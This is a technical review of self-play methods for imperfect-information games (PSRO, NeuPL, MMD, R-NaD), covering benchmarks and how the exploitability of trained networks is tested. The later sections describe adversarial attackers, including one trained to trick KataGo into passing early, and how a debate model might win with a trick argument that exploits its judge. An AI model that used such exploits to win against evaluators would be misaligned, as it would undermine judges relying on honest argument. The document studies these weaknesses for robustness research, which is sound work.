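Exploitability can rise from one PSRO iteration to the next. Suppose policy B wins 0.1 per game on average against policy A, policy C wins 1 against B, and A and C tie. A population containing only A has an exploitability of 0.1. PSRO adds B, the best response to A. Since B beats A, the equilibrium between the two is to always play B, and exploitability rises to 1. A developer who stopped at this point would have a more exploitable policy than the one they started with. The next iteration adds C, and exploitability falls to 0.

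*Policy Space Diversity for Non-Transitive Games* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) therefore tracks *population exploitability*, the lowest exploitability of any mixture the population could play. It never rises, because the old mixtures remain available when a new policy is added, and the paper proves that in finite games PSRO brings it to 0 after finitely many iterations. In the example it falls from 0.1 to 0.091 and then to 0. The value 0.091 comes from a mixture that plays A in ten games out of eleven and B in the other. The equilibrium solver misses this mixture because its solution is computed only against opponents in the population, which doesn't yet include C.

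Anytime PSRO, which McAleer and colleagues proposed in 2022, aims for that mixture directly. As Yao and colleagues describe this type of variant, one player is restricted to its population while the opponent may use any policy, and a no-regret method sets the restricted player's weights. This guarantees that the meta-strategy's exploitability doesn't rise from one iteration to the next. But the opponent's best policy still has to be found by reinforcement learning, so in a large game the guarantee depends on how close the learned policy comes to the best one.

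Other variants reward new policies for being different from the old ones. Most measure difference by payoffs against the existing opponents, but Yao and colleagues prove that a population can become more diverse in this sense without becoming less exploitable. A policy can get unusual payoffs simply by playing badly. Yao and colleagues' method instead rewards a new policy for its distance from every mixture the population can already play, which at least pushes the search towards new mixtures.

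A PSRO run that stops when a new policy fails to beat the current mixture may stop too early. In *NeuPL*, Liu, Marris and colleagues (2022) trained new agents against fixed mixtures in running-with-scissors, a game in which two players move around a grid collecting rock, paper and scissors and see only the squares near them. Agents that started from random weights learned to beat an equilibrium mixture of the first two policies, but failed to beat mixtures of the first four and the first seven despite long training. Agents that inherited parts of a trained network beat the same mixtures. A PSRO run that trained each new policy from scratch could therefore have stopped at that point with a mixture that was still exploitable.

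### How many policies it can take

Double oracle with exact best responses always reaches an equilibrium of a finite game. Zhang and Sandholm (2024) show in *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games* that this can take exponentially long.

In their main example, each player picks a number from 0 to $2^k-1$ by choosing $k$ binary digits one at a time, without seeing the other's digits. The higher number wins 1 point, or 2 points if it is higher by exactly one. The equilibrium is simply to always pick $2^k-1$. But if $M$ is the highest number in either population, no best response is higher than $M+1$, because beating $M$ by exactly one earns the extra point. The highest number in the populations therefore rises by at most one per iteration.

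With 20 digits there are about a million numbers. Double oracle needs at least 350,000 iterations on average when it starts from random policies. Until then, a best response wins at least 1 point per game against either player's meta-strategy. A different tie-breaking rule can't help, because the equilibrium of the small game and the best responses to it are unique at every iteration.

In another of their games, one player picks a string of $k$ binary digits and the other tries to guess it. A single network that picks each digit uniformly at random plays the equilibrium. Double oracle adds only deterministic policies, so it needs exponentially many of them to play the equilibrium exactly. It approximates the equilibrium much sooner in this game, with an error of $1/t$ after $2t$ iterations. Still, the example gives a reason to prefer one randomizing network to a large population, apart from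 the resources needed to serve the population.

Poker and debate with a full transcript are different, because each position in these games records how play got there. For tree-like zero-sum games such as these, Zhang and Sandholm's exponential bound holds only under the worst possible choice of starting policies, equilibria and best responses. The bound disappears if the algorithm accepts only new policies that improve the payoff by some minimum amount. Zhang and Sandholm also note that in practice tens or hundreds of iterations have been enough for strong play, even in games too large to enumerate. In theory, the tree-like form helps little with debate, because the tree has a branch for every possible transcript, and even a number of iterations proportional to its size would be too many to run.

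### Getting down to one network

The direct route is to distil the meta-strategy like any other finished mixture, with all the errors that distillation brings.

Games between equilibrium policies contain few examples of how to punish a bad move. PSRO makes this problem easier to deal with because its population also includes policies with little or no weight in the final meta-strategy. Each of these was trained to beat some earlier mixture, so it can serve as an opponent without further training. A developer can have the final mixture play against all of them and train the student to imitate only the mixture's side.

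*Iterative Empirical Game Solving via Single Policy Best Response* (Smith, Anthony and Wellman, 2021) presents a method called Mixed-Oracles. As Liu and colleagues describe it, the method trains a separate response to each opponent policy instead of one response to the whole mixture. To answer a mixture, it combines the value estimates of these responses, weighted by how likely each opponent is. This lets knowledge accumulate over iterations, but the result is still a best response. In rock-paper-scissors, with the three opponents equally likely, the combined value of every action is 0, so the estimates don't show that the player should randomize. The combination also undervalues moves that reveal which opponent is playing, because each estimate is calculated as if the player already knew.

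### One network that can play every member

NeuPL (neural population learning) stores the whole population in a single network with an extra input. Member $i$ is the network's behaviour when this input is $\sigma_i$, the mixture of members that $i$ is trained to beat. All members keep training together, so none of them enters the population half-finished, and what one learns about the game is available to the others. Liu and colleagues prove that under certain assumptions about the best responses and the solver, the members converge to the same kind of sequence of best responses that PSRO is meant to produce. With enough members, this sequence includes an equilibrium.

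A developer could deploy this network and play it like a checkpoint mixture, drawing a member before each game and setting the input to select it. This requires keeping only one set of weights in memory, and it avoids imitation error because no student has to copy the mixture.

In running-with-scissors, Liu and colleagues measured relative population performance rather than exploitability. This is the value of the small game in which each side picks a policy from its own population. By this measure, a NeuPL population of up to eight policies beat PSRO populations of eight, even those that had twice as many training updates. Allowing more than eight policies helped little, and the number of distinct policies levelled off at 12. Liu and colleagues suspect that a reliable exploiter had become too difficult to find by then.

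Relative population performance can be a very misleading guide to exploitability. In an example adapted from the same paper, a population of rock and paper gets the maximum score of 1 against a population containing only scissors, by always playing rock. But even the least exploitable mixture of rock and paper, which plays paper twice as often as rock, loses an average of 1/3 per game to a best response.

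*Simplex Neural Population Learning* (Liu, Lanctot and colleagues, 2022) extends the network so that it can respond to any mixture of its members. In some training games, the program picks random weights over the members, gives them to the network as input, uses them as probabilities to draw an opponent, and trains the network to win. After training, a user who expects a particular mix of opponents can enter its weights and get a response to that mix, while a user with no idea what to expect can enter equal weights. The network then treats every member as equally likely at first and adapts as the opponent's moves reveal which member it is.

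This equal-weights policy is appealing for deployment because it is a single policy and doesn't require randomly drawing a member of the population. In five-card Goofspiel, a bidding game, it earned about as much as the equilibrium mixture against random mixtures of the population. In running-with-scissors it earned far more, probably because players can watch each other before they commit to a plan, whereas the equilibrium mixture commits to one member at the start.

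But these are average winnings against opponents from a known population, and a policy can raise them while becoming more exploitable. For example, in rock-paper-scissors where a win with rock is worth 2 points instead of 1, the best response to an equally weighted population of the three pure policies is to always play rock. This earns an average of 1/3 point per game against that population, while the equilibrium mixture earns 0. By the study's measure, always playing rock is the better policy, even though it loses every game to an opponent who always plays paper.

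Liu and colleagues say that the equilibrium mixture is the safe choice, in the sense that no mixture of the population can beat it on average. The equal-weights policy has no such guarantee. It may still be hard to exploit in a long game where it can adapt, but testing this would require training a best response against it.

### Routing and merging inside the loop

Two newer methods do merge several policies into one network, though only as a step in training the population.

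*Conflux-PSRO* (Huang, Lian and colleagues, 2025) selects a few policies that have high weight in the meta-strategy and differ from each other (three in Leduc hold'em, five in Goofspiel). It then trains a routing policy that chooses which of them acts at each decision. Finally, it distils the router and its policies into a single network, which joins the population as a new best response. The distillation rewards the student for winning, for staying close to the router and for differing from existing policies. It measures closeness with reverse KL, which hardly penalizes the student for dropping some of the router's behaviour.

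They argue that choosing a policy at every decision should do at least as well as choosing one per game. This is true against a fixed opponent, because the router can always stick with the best single policy, but it isn't true for exploitability. In rock-paper-scissors, a router that always takes the option with the highest estimated value plays the same action every time, whatever policies it can choose from.

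Huang and colleagues come closer than the NeuPL papers to comparing a policy before and after merging. They trained one new policy at each stage of an existing population, with and without distillation, and measured its payoff against the opponent's meta-strategy over 1,000 games. Distillation lowered the payoff slightly, but the distilled policies still did better than ordinary best responses at almost every stage. In Goofspiel, where the maximum payoff is 1, they did better by 0.2 on average. Over complete training runs, the meta-strategy was about equally exploitable with and without distillation.

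That is good evidence that distillation doesn't harm the population. But the reported exploitability is for the final meta-strategy, which is also what Conflux-PSRO returns. Huang and colleagues don't report the exploitability of a distilled network playing alone, and there is no reason to expect it to be low, since each of these networks is a best response.

*Fusion-PSRO* (Lian, 2024) averages the weights of several networks to get a starting point for training the next best response. The averaged network is not meant to be the final policy. In Leduc hold'em and Liar's Dice, runs with this starting point ended with less exploitable meta-strategies than runs without it. In Liar's Dice, new policies also scored higher from the start of training than policies trained from scratch. Lian argues that when the networks' weights are similar, their average approximates an equilibrium policy of the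 small game. The evidence offered is the meta-strategy's exploitability, which does not test the averaged network itself.

Besides ignoring the reach weights, the method passes the meta-strategy's probabilities through a softmax, which makes them more equal. Probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 become 0.43, 0.32 and 0.26, so the networks aren't combined in equilibrium proportions. These errors would matter if someone deployed the averaged network, but they don't matter when it is used as a starting point, which only has to save training time.

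### Leagues, and populations of language models

AlphaStar, DeepMind's 2019 StarCraft program, is the best-known product of population training. Liu and colleagues describe its league as a practical variation of PSRO with close to a thousand agents, which *collectively* became robust to exploits. That robustness doesn't carry over to a single agent playing alone, just as always playing scissors is exploitable even though playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability is not.

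Testing the agent against every other member of the league wouldn't show that its exploitability is low either. In a league of rock and paper, paper never loses, but its exploitability is 1 because scissors always beats it. A thousand trained agents make a much harder test, but they still include only opponents that the league has already found. The best response might be a strategy that no member plays, so the agent's worst result in the league is only a lower bound on what a best response could win.

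Language models have been used both to write policies and as players. *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026) uses them to write interpretable policies for games, and these policies make up the population. *Policy Space Response Oracles* (2024), a survey, lists a game-theoretic framework for red teaming, the search for inputs that make a language model misbehave. In that framework, a language model is itself a player, as it would be in debate.

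A PSRO population for debate would consist of debaters each trained to win against a mixture of earlier ones. With 20 debaters per side and 200 debates per pairing, filling in the payoff table would take 80,000 judged debates, and each win rate would still have a standard error of up to 0.035. At ten minutes per debate, human judges would need over 13,000 hours, so in practice a model would have to do most of the judging. Adding one more debater per side would require training both and judging another 8,200 debates across 41 new pairings.

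NeuPL's design would suit language models well, because the extra input could be a label in the prompt specifying which debater to play. The model might learn to ignore the label without anyone noticing. The mixture would then be a single policy, even though the meta-strategy still lists 20. A developer can check for this by comparing the probabilities the model gives to the same statement under different labels.

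The other risk comes at deployment. If someone leaves out the label to get "the" debate-trained model, the network receives an input it was never trained on. Its behaviour might not match any member of the population or any mixture of them, and the payoff table contains no information about that behaviour.

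## Training so that the last network needs no averaging

The methods so far let self-play cycle and extract a good policy from the training history afterwards. The alternative is to change the training rule so that the last policy is itself close to equilibrium. One way is to have every player play the running average during training. The other is to pull the policy towards a reference policy, which damps the cycles. Researchers who train neural networks mostly use the second.

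### Playing the average during training

*From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (Cai, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes A2L, a procedure that turns any learning algorithm whose average strategy converges into one whose last strategy converges. In iteration $t$, each player's original algorithm proposes a strategy $x_t$, but the player plays $\bar x_t$, the mean of all proposals so far. The player then observes $\bar u_t$, a list of what each of its actions would have earned against the opponent's mean strategy.

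The private algorithm can't use this list directly. It needs the payoffs against the opponent's newest proposal, which nobody has played. But payoffs are linear in the opponent's strategy, so the payoff against a mean of $t$ proposals is the mean of $t$ payoffs, and the player can work out the missing one:

$$u_t=t\,\bar u_t-\sum_{k<t}u_k.$$

Suppose the opponent's first two proposals in rock-paper-scissors are rock and then paper. In the first iteration the opponent plays rock, and rock, paper and scissors would earn the player 0, 1 and −1. In the second, the opponent plays rock and paper half the time each, and the three actions would earn −0.5, 0.5 and 0. Doubling these numbers and subtracting the first list gives −1, 0 and 1, which are the payoffs against paper.

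The private algorithm therefore gets the same feedback and makes the same proposals as in ordinary self-play. In iteration $t$, A2L plays the average strategy that ordinary self-play would have reached by then, with the same guarantee.

Cai and his co-authors apply A2L to optimistic multiplicative weights, an algorithm that favours actions with high past payoffs and counts the latest payoffs twice. If the players have $d_1$ and $d_2$ actions and payoffs are between 0 and 1, neither player can gain more than $2(\ln d_1+\ln d_2)/T$ by deviating from the strategies played in iteration $T$. For 1,000 actions each and 1,000 iterations, this bound is 0.028. Without A2L, the algorithm's last strategy can take arbitrarily long to converge.

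This rate requires linear payoffs, players who all follow the procedure, and feedback on every action. If players see only the result of the action they took, they must estimate the payoff of every action, and the subtraction magnifies their errors. An error of 0.001 in each observed mean can grow to almost 2 after 1,000 iterations. The version of A2L for this setting therefore keeps the $t$-th strategy fixed for a number of games that grows like $t^4$. With three actions and the paper's failure parameter set to 0.05, the hundredth strategy takes about 900 million games. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the error falls like $T^{-1/5}$ in the number of games $T$, so halving the error takes 32 times as many games.

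A neural network can only imitate the running mean, so each player's imitation errors would distort the payoffs that the other observes, and the subtraction would multiply those distortions by up to $t$. Players could instead draw a stored checkpoint for each game, but then the "last strategy" would be a checkpoint mixture, which the developer was trying to avoid. In games with several moves, the mean must also be reach-weighted.

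A2L is useful for players who must play well throughout learning. A developer who deploys only once would gain little from it because, as Cai and colleagues point out, anyone who needs a good strategy only at the end can run an ordinary algorithm and output its average in the final step.

### A pull towards a reference policy

Magnetic mirror descent (MMD), which Samuel Sokota and co-authors proposed in 2023, never computes an average. Rudolph and colleagues write its update as

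$$\pi_{t+1}=\arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb E_{a\sim\pi}\,q(a)-\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\rho)-\frac1\eta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\pi_t).$$

The first term favours actions with a high value $q(a)$ against the current opponent. The second, with strength $\alpha$, penalizes divergence from a fixed reference policy $\rho$, called the magnet, which is often the uniform policy. The third penalizes divergence from the current policy, so a small step size $\eta$ keeps updates small.

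Solving for the probability of each action gives

$$\pi_{t+1}(a)\propto\left[\pi_t(a)\,\rho(a)^{\alpha\eta}\,e^{\eta q(a)}\right]^{1/(1+\alpha\eta)}.$$

With $\alpha=0$ this is ordinary multiplicative weights, whose policies circle the equilibrium and drift slowly outwards. With a positive $\alpha$ the exponent is below 1, so each update reduces the weight of the old log-probabilities. For $\alpha=0.2$ and $\eta=0.1$, they lose 2% of their weight per update, and about 14% is left after 100 updates. The outward drift per update is proportional to $\eta^2$ and the inward pull to $\alpha\eta$, so the pull is stronger if $\eta$ is small enough relative to $\alpha$. Under a condition of this kind, the last policy converges.

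It converges to a *regularised* equilibrium, in which each player maximises its payoff minus $\alpha$ times its divergence from the reference. The table shows the resulting error in the version of rock-paper-scissors where a win with rock scores 2 points. The last column gives one player's loss per game to a best response.

| Target of training | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
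| True equilibrium | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Uniform reference, α = 1 | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| Uniform reference, α = 0.2 | 0.29 | 0.49 | 0.22 | 0.065 |
| Uniform reference, α = 0.05 | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.017 |
| α = 0.2, reference moved once | 0.25 | 0.51 | 0.24 | 0.013 |
| α = 0.2, reference moved twice | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.008 |

For small $\alpha$, the loss is roughly proportional to $\alpha$, so a developer can reduce it by weakening the pull as training goes on. But the largest safe step size also shrinks with $\alpha$, which slows training.

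### Moving the reference

Regularised Nash Dynamics (R-NaD), the method behind DeepMind's Stratego program DeepNash, keeps $\alpha$ fixed and moves the reference instead. Once the policy settles, it becomes the new reference and training continues. The last two rows of the table show the effect. If the reference is already an equilibrium, the pull no longer draws the policy away from equilibrium, so a strong pull leaves no permanent error.

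Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *NashPG*, prove that an idealized form of this method converges to an equilibrium. They run MMD to convergence in each round and then reset the reference, and every round brings the policies strictly closer to equilibrium. The proof requires an equilibrium that gives every complete plan a positive probability. Many games have no such equilibrium, because good players never make certain moves.

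Yu and colleagues' practical algorithm, NashPG, replaces the exact calculation with sampled games, stops each round after a fixed number of updates, and penalizes divergence move by move instead of over complete plans. They say that NashPG has no convergence guarantee. R-NaD's guarantee also assumes that every round reaches its exact solution, so it doesn't cover the neural version.

In Kuhn and Leduc poker, MMD, R-NaD and NashPG all reached their lowest exploitability at intermediate strengths of the pull. Noise disrupted convergence when the pull was too weak. When it was too strong, MMD settled further from equilibrium, while R-NaD and NashPG stayed stable but improved slowly. A strength of 0.2 worked well for all three.

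*GARIP*, a single-author preprint, uses the policy's own running average as the reference. It ties with R-NaD when each method uses its best settings, and its claimed advantage is a safer default. In a small grid game, none of 40 GARIP runs with the usual averaging rate ended in an easily exploited policy, compared with 10 of 40 R-NaD runs with a reset every 200 updates. Over all the settings tested, the two methods' failure rates, 25% and 32%, were statistically indistinguishable. The convergence proof covers only policies that start near an equilibrium. In larger games, a strong pull toward the average sometimes made the policy and its average settle on the same exploitable strategy.

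### The comparison by Rudolph and colleagues

Common policy-gradient methods already contain something close to MMD's three terms. PPO (proximal policy optimization), a widely used one, increases the probability of actions that did better than expected and limits the size of each update. It usually also includes an entropy bonus, which rewards randomness. A policy's divergence from the uniform policy equals a constant minus its entropy, so this bonus pulls the policy towards a uniform reference. Rudolph and colleagues therefore hypothesized that such methods, if properly tuned, do at least as well as deep learning methods based on fictitious play, double oracle or CFR.

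The comparison covered seven algorithms. Three were generic policy-gradient methods: PPO, MMD, and PPG (phasic policy gradient, a relative of PPO that trains its value estimates in separate phases). The others were R-NaD, NFSP with its average-policy network, PSRO with its population, and ESCHER, a CFR-based method that avoids the large sampling weights of *DREAM*.

The five games are far larger than Leduc. Four of them are the ordinary and "abrupt" versions of Dark Hex and Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe, both played on a board with nine cells, where players don't see each other's moves. A player who tries an occupied cell picks another one in the ordinary version and loses the turn in the abrupt version. The fifth game is Liar's Dice with two five-sided dice per player, which has 15.7 million information states. OpenSpiel's best-response calculation runs out of memory on all five, so Rudolph and colleagues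 wrote their own, which computes exact exploitability in under two minutes.

The first stage of the experiment tested 50 random combinations of settings for each pairing of algorithm and game, with three runs per combination, for a total of 5,250 runs. The second stage reran the five best combinations for each pairing ten times each with new random seeds, which added 1,750 runs. The new seeds matter because the best of 50 combinations scored well partly by luck. Every run lasted 10 million steps and used networks of the same size. The experiment took over 345,000 processor hours in total.

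MMD, PPO and PPG had the lowest exploitability and were about equal. NFSP and R-NaD matched or came close to them in some games but usually did worse. PSRO was mostly far behind, and ESCHER was uncompetitive in every game. Matches between the trained policies gave a similar ranking.

The paper shows the main comparison as box plots, but its tables give exact figures for PSRO and for conventional solvers that store the whole strategy in a table. A win scores 1 and a loss scores −1. PSRO's figures are sums divided by two, so their maximum is 1. The paper's formula for the solvers omits this division, so their figures may be twice what they would be on PSRO's scale.

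| Game | Information states (millions) | Discounted CFR, table | Fictitious play, table | PSRO, 10th percentile of settings | PSRO, median setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark Hex | 6.1 | 0.0000004 | 0.0000002 | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| Abrupt Dark Hex | 27.3 | 0.0010 | 0.19 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | 6.0 | 0.0004 | 0.10 | 0.79 | 0.99 |
| Abrupt Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | 23.3 | 0.0004 | 0.29 | 0.80 | 0.99 |

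After 512 iterations, fictitious play was still much more exploitable than discounted CFR in three of the four games, even with exact best responses and an exact average. At least part of its weakness therefore does not come from neural networks.

In ordinary Dark Hex, the first player has a deterministic strategy that always wins, so a single best response can be an equilibrium policy without any averaging. It was also the only game in which PSRO found equilibria in some runs.

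Rudolph and colleagues tested whether PSRO did poorly because each new policy was trained too briefly. They raised the range of training lengths from 125–8,000 games per new policy to 2,500–160,000. The 10th percentile got worse in all four games, for example from 0.75 to 0.93 in Abrupt Dark Hex, probably because the total budget was fixed and training each policy for longer left time for fewer policies.

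In the paper's check of the MMD implementation, exploitability after 10 million steps was about 0.14 in Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe and 0.20 in Abrupt Dark Hex. These figures are far lower than PSRO's but still hundreds of times higher than the solver's. If no games were drawn, an exploitability of 0.20 would mean an opponent could win 60% of the time. The last network of a good policy-gradient run may therefore be the best neural policy available at this budget and still have substantial weaknesses.

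Much of PPO's earlier reputation as a weak baseline for such games comes from poor tuning. The entropy coefficients that performed best on average across the policy-gradient runs were between 0.05 and 0.2, whereas the defaults in seven popular libraries range from 0 to 0.01. PPO self-play with default settings may therefore have too little entropy regularisation to stop the cycling. Rudolph and colleagues kept the entropy coefficient constant during training, so their networks could at best approach a regularised equilibrium.

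They acknowledge several limits to the benchmark. Four of the five games are similar to each other. They tested only the original versions of NFSP and PSRO and a single CFR-based method, although dozens of variants exist and some might do better. Their search may have missed good settings, and preliminary experiments suggested that all the algorithms would have kept improving after 10 million steps. They also ask readers to scrutinize their tuning of the rival methods, because they had predicted those methods would lose.

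Because the benchmark compares whole algorithms, it also can't show how much exploitability the averaging step adds. NFSP's result depends on the quality of its best responses, the progress of fictitious play and the imitation error of its average-policy network, and the benchmark doesn't separate these effects as Steinberger's experiments did for Deep CFR. PSRO did much worse than NFSP even though its mixture needs no imitating network, which suggests that averaging was not the main problem.

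### Results since the benchmark

Yu and colleagues independently tested part of the hypothesis. They trained the best responses in NFSP and PSRO with PPO, a stronger learner, but both methods still often converged more slowly than NashPG. In some games, NFSP and PSRO also ended up more exploitable than the methods with a reference policy.

Yu and colleagues also found that R-NaD's update rule was probably a reason for its mediocre results. When they replaced the rule with PPO but kept the moving reference, R-NaD improved greatly in the larger games and nearly matched NashPG in some of them, although it got worse in some of the smallest. The benchmark is therefore weak evidence against moving references. In head-to-head play, NashPG beat MMD by an average of 0.11 of the paper's payoff units per game in no-limit Texas hold'em. Its lead in Liar's Dice and Battleship was within one standard deviation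 of zero.

*GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that its policy-gradient method, VRPO, had over 15% lower exact exploitability than MMD, PPG and two versions of PPO in every game tested. VRPO used about 5% more computation.

Xu and colleagues included only two early policy-gradient methods when they tested their improved versions of deep CFR. They left out PPO and MMD, so their results can't show whether newer CFR methods have closed the gap.

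Policy-gradient training doesn't always remove the need for averaging, either. *How Much Due Diligence Before You Bid?* (2026), a study of takeover auctions, evaluates PPO and PPG on an average over the later part of training, on the grounds that the last policy cycles around the equilibrium. It averages the bid probabilities in each information state, which is correct here because each bidder acts only once per auction. The games are also small enough to store the result in a table. Neither condition holds for a debate between language models.

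*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) trains a program to play an online strategy game in which players see only the area around their own territory. The program trains with PPO and an entropy bonus, always against its current self. The paper also replaces the last network for deployment, using an exponential moving average of the network's weights, in which older weights count for less and less. It reports that this average was consistently stronger than the last network. The program won 82.5% of 1,147 rated games and beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18.

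The regret theorem doesn't cover averaged weights, but averaging weights may work because networks a few updates apart are so similar that it has nearly the same effect as averaging their outputs. Straka and colleagues suggest that averaging weights smooths out the abrupt changes from single updates. Removing this noise makes a network play better, but a moving average over much less than a full cycle would still follow the cycle.

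The strongest large-scale result for training with a pull comes from Stratego, a board game with over $10^{33}$ possible hidden arrangements of pieces. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes Ataraxos, a program trained with a strong pull and large updates at first, both of which are reduced during training. Early training is therefore fast, and the final policy has little of the error that a constant pull would cause. Training cost a few thousand dollars, compared with millions for the DeepNash project.

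Ataraxos played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, and won 15, lost 1 and drew 4. Niemeijer knew that the program would not adapt to him, had three weeks to look for weaknesses, and earned $100 per win. This is a harder test than games against a fixed set of programs, but one expert with 20 games is still a much weaker opponent than a best response. The result also depends on search as well as the last network. Before each move, Ataraxos samples possible arrangements of the opponent's pieces, plays out its options and applies one more training update to that decision. It uses the network without search only to choose the initial setup.

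### The starting model as a reference in debate

Developers who train language models by reinforcement learning often penalize divergence from the starting model. In debate training, that model would serve as MMD's fixed reference, and the penalty could damp the cycles. The penalty would also determine which weaknesses remain at the regularized equilibrium.

Suppose a debater maximizes its probability of winning minus $\alpha$ times its divergence from the starting model. At the regularised equilibrium, no other policy scores higher *after* the penalty, but another policy can still win more often, by up to $\alpha$ times its additional divergence. For example, suppose the starting model would produce a certain trick argument, in any wording, with probability $e^{-50}$. Always using the trick gives a divergence of about 50 nats, so the penalty is 0.5 when $\alpha=0.01$. If the trick raises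 the probability of winning by 0.4, a debater trained with the penalty scores higher without it, and its opponent never has to learn how to answer it. An attacker trained without the penalty gains the full 0.4 by using the trick.

With $\alpha=0.001$ the penalty falls to 0.05 and the trick becomes worth using, but during training the model still has to discover an argument that it almost never writes. Resetting the reference to the latest debater, as in R-NaD, would measure the penalty from the debater's current behaviour and could gradually remove the error. However, the penalty would no longer keep the debater close to the starting model, which developers often want so that the text stays readable while the model learns to please the judge.

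## Testing how exploitable a finished network is

The convergence proofs for self-play assume exact updates, exact averages or both. A deployed network was trained on sampled games until the budget ran out, and it may choose its moves with settings not used in training. Its developer therefore has to measure the exploitability of the policy as deployed, including its sampling temperature and any search it does before a move.

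*PokaiTrainer* (2026) describes a program for competitive Pokémon battles that runs CFR before each decision. How exploitable the program is depends heavily on how it chooses an action from CFR's probabilities. If it samples from them unchanged, an opponent's best response gains an average of 0.0004 per decision, according to the program's own estimates of the payoffs, which lie between −1 and 1. The gain rises to 0.032 at a temperature of 0.5, and to 0.117 if the program always takes the most probable action, as it did in the evaluation games.

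### From exact best responses to trained attackers

In a small game, a program can calculate a network's exploitability exactly. It lists the network's action probabilities at every information state, then works backwards from the end of the game, picking the attacker's best action at each decision. Yu and colleagues did this for Kuhn and Leduc poker, and Rudolph and colleagues did it for games with up to 27 million information states. Specialized poker software has done it for two-player limit Texas hold'em, which has about $10^{14}$ decision points. The no-limit version has about $10^{160}$, too many for an exact calculation.

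For larger games, Timbers, Bard and colleagues describe a general method in *Approximate Exploitability* (2022). They freeze the policy they want to test and train an opponent against it. Freezing one side turns the game into a single-player problem whose optimal policy is a best response to the frozen policy.

The attacker searches before each move. It has access to the frozen policy, so it can use Bayes' rule to calculate how likely each hidden situation is, given the opponent's moves so far. It samples one of these situations and plays forward, using the frozen policy to choose the opponent's moves. When it reaches a new position, a neural network estimates how well the attacker will do from there. After many such simulations, the attacker picks a move. The network trains on the finished games. Each experiment took 100,000 learning steps and used about 132 of Google's specialized AI chips,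 nearly all of them for playing games.

The attacker's average winnings, minus the value of the game, are a lower bound on exploitability. The attacker plays a legal policy, and no legal policy can earn more than a best response. (A developer who keeps the best of many attackers should measure it again on fresh games, because it probably also had some luck.)

Timbers and colleagues checked the method on simple policies whose exact exploitability is known. The table shows results for limit Texas hold'em, in thousandths of a big blind per hand, summed over the two seats. Local best response is an older method designed for poker.

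| Frozen policy | Exact best response | Trained attacker | Local best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always fold | 1,500 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Always call | 2,330 | 2,270 | 2,310 |
| Random | 8,800 | 7,960 | 5,690 |

The trained attacker found at least 90% of the available winnings in each case, but these policies ignore their own cards and lose heavily to almost any sensible opponent. A near-equilibrium policy leaves much less to find, and an attacker can easily miss all of it.

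Many researchers now train attackers in this way. In their larger games, Yu and colleagues train a new PPO attacker for 10,000 updates against each checkpoint they evaluate. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) trained DQN attackers against checkpoints of a program for Liar's Poker, a bluffing game. The attackers won about 1.0 per round against a checkpoint from early in training and less against later ones. The later checkpoints may well be less exploitable, or their weaknesses may have been too hard for DQN to find.

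### Local best response in poker

*Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (Lisý and Bowling, 2016) introduced local best response, which needs no training. It keeps a probability for each of the 1,326 hands the opponent could hold and updates these after every action by checking how the frozen program would have played each hand. On its turn, it compares folding, calling and various bets, assuming that the opponent may fold to a bet but that otherwise nobody will bet again for the rest of the hand. This crude assumption can only weaken the attacker, so the result is still a lower bound on the program's exploitability.

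Tests of four programs from the annual computer poker competition, including the second- and third-placed programs of 2016, found with 97.5% confidence that each loses more than 3,180 thousandths of a big blind per hand to a best response, averaged over the two seats. A player who folds every hand loses 750. The matches between the top three programs in 2016 all ended with margins below 24, so the competition results did not reveal these weaknesses, which are more than a hundred times as large.

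The measured loss depends heavily on what the attacker is allowed to do. In rounds where the attacker is not active, it only checks or calls. Slumbot came second in 2016. The other program in the table distinguishes every possible hand but uses only four actions: fold, call, bet the size of the pot, or bet everything.

| Actions open to the attacker | Active rounds | Wins against Slumbot | Wins against the four-action program |
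|---|---|---|---|
| Fold, call | all four | 522 | −424 |
| Fold, call, bet the pot, bet everything | last two | 4,020 | −536 |
| Fold, call, 56 bet sizes | all four | 763 | 1,607 |
| Fold, call, 56 bet sizes | last two | 3,763 | 2,403 |

An attacker that can bet from the start wins only a fifth as much against Slumbot as one that must wait until the third round. The early bettor is greedy and makes large bets before it has learned much about the opponent's hand.

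The second row of the last column shows a failed attack. The attacker loses 536 to the four-action program, although an exact best response with the same four actions wins 90. The program would have looked very safe if Lisý and Bowling had stopped there, but the same simple attacker wins 2,403 with more bet sizes.

These programs use variants of CFR to solve a simplified game in which similar hands count as the same hand. Lisý and Bowling say that recent programs have generally converged well within that game. The programs' weaknesses come mostly from the simplification rather than from poor training. Low exploitability in a simplified game, such as the one Zinkevich and colleagues used, therefore doesn't guarantee low exploitability in the full game.

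### Attacks on superhuman Go programs

Go has no hidden information, and its best programs play far better than any human. Yet in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained attackers that beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, in nearly every game.

The attacker was a new network trained from random weights against a frozen KataGo, with only the attacker's moves used as training data. When the attacker searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. An attacker that loses every game has little to learn from, so training started against an early KataGo checkpoint and moved on to stronger ones as the attacker improved.

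The first attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo's network playing without search. It tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. Training the attacker took 20.4 GPU-days, or 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo.

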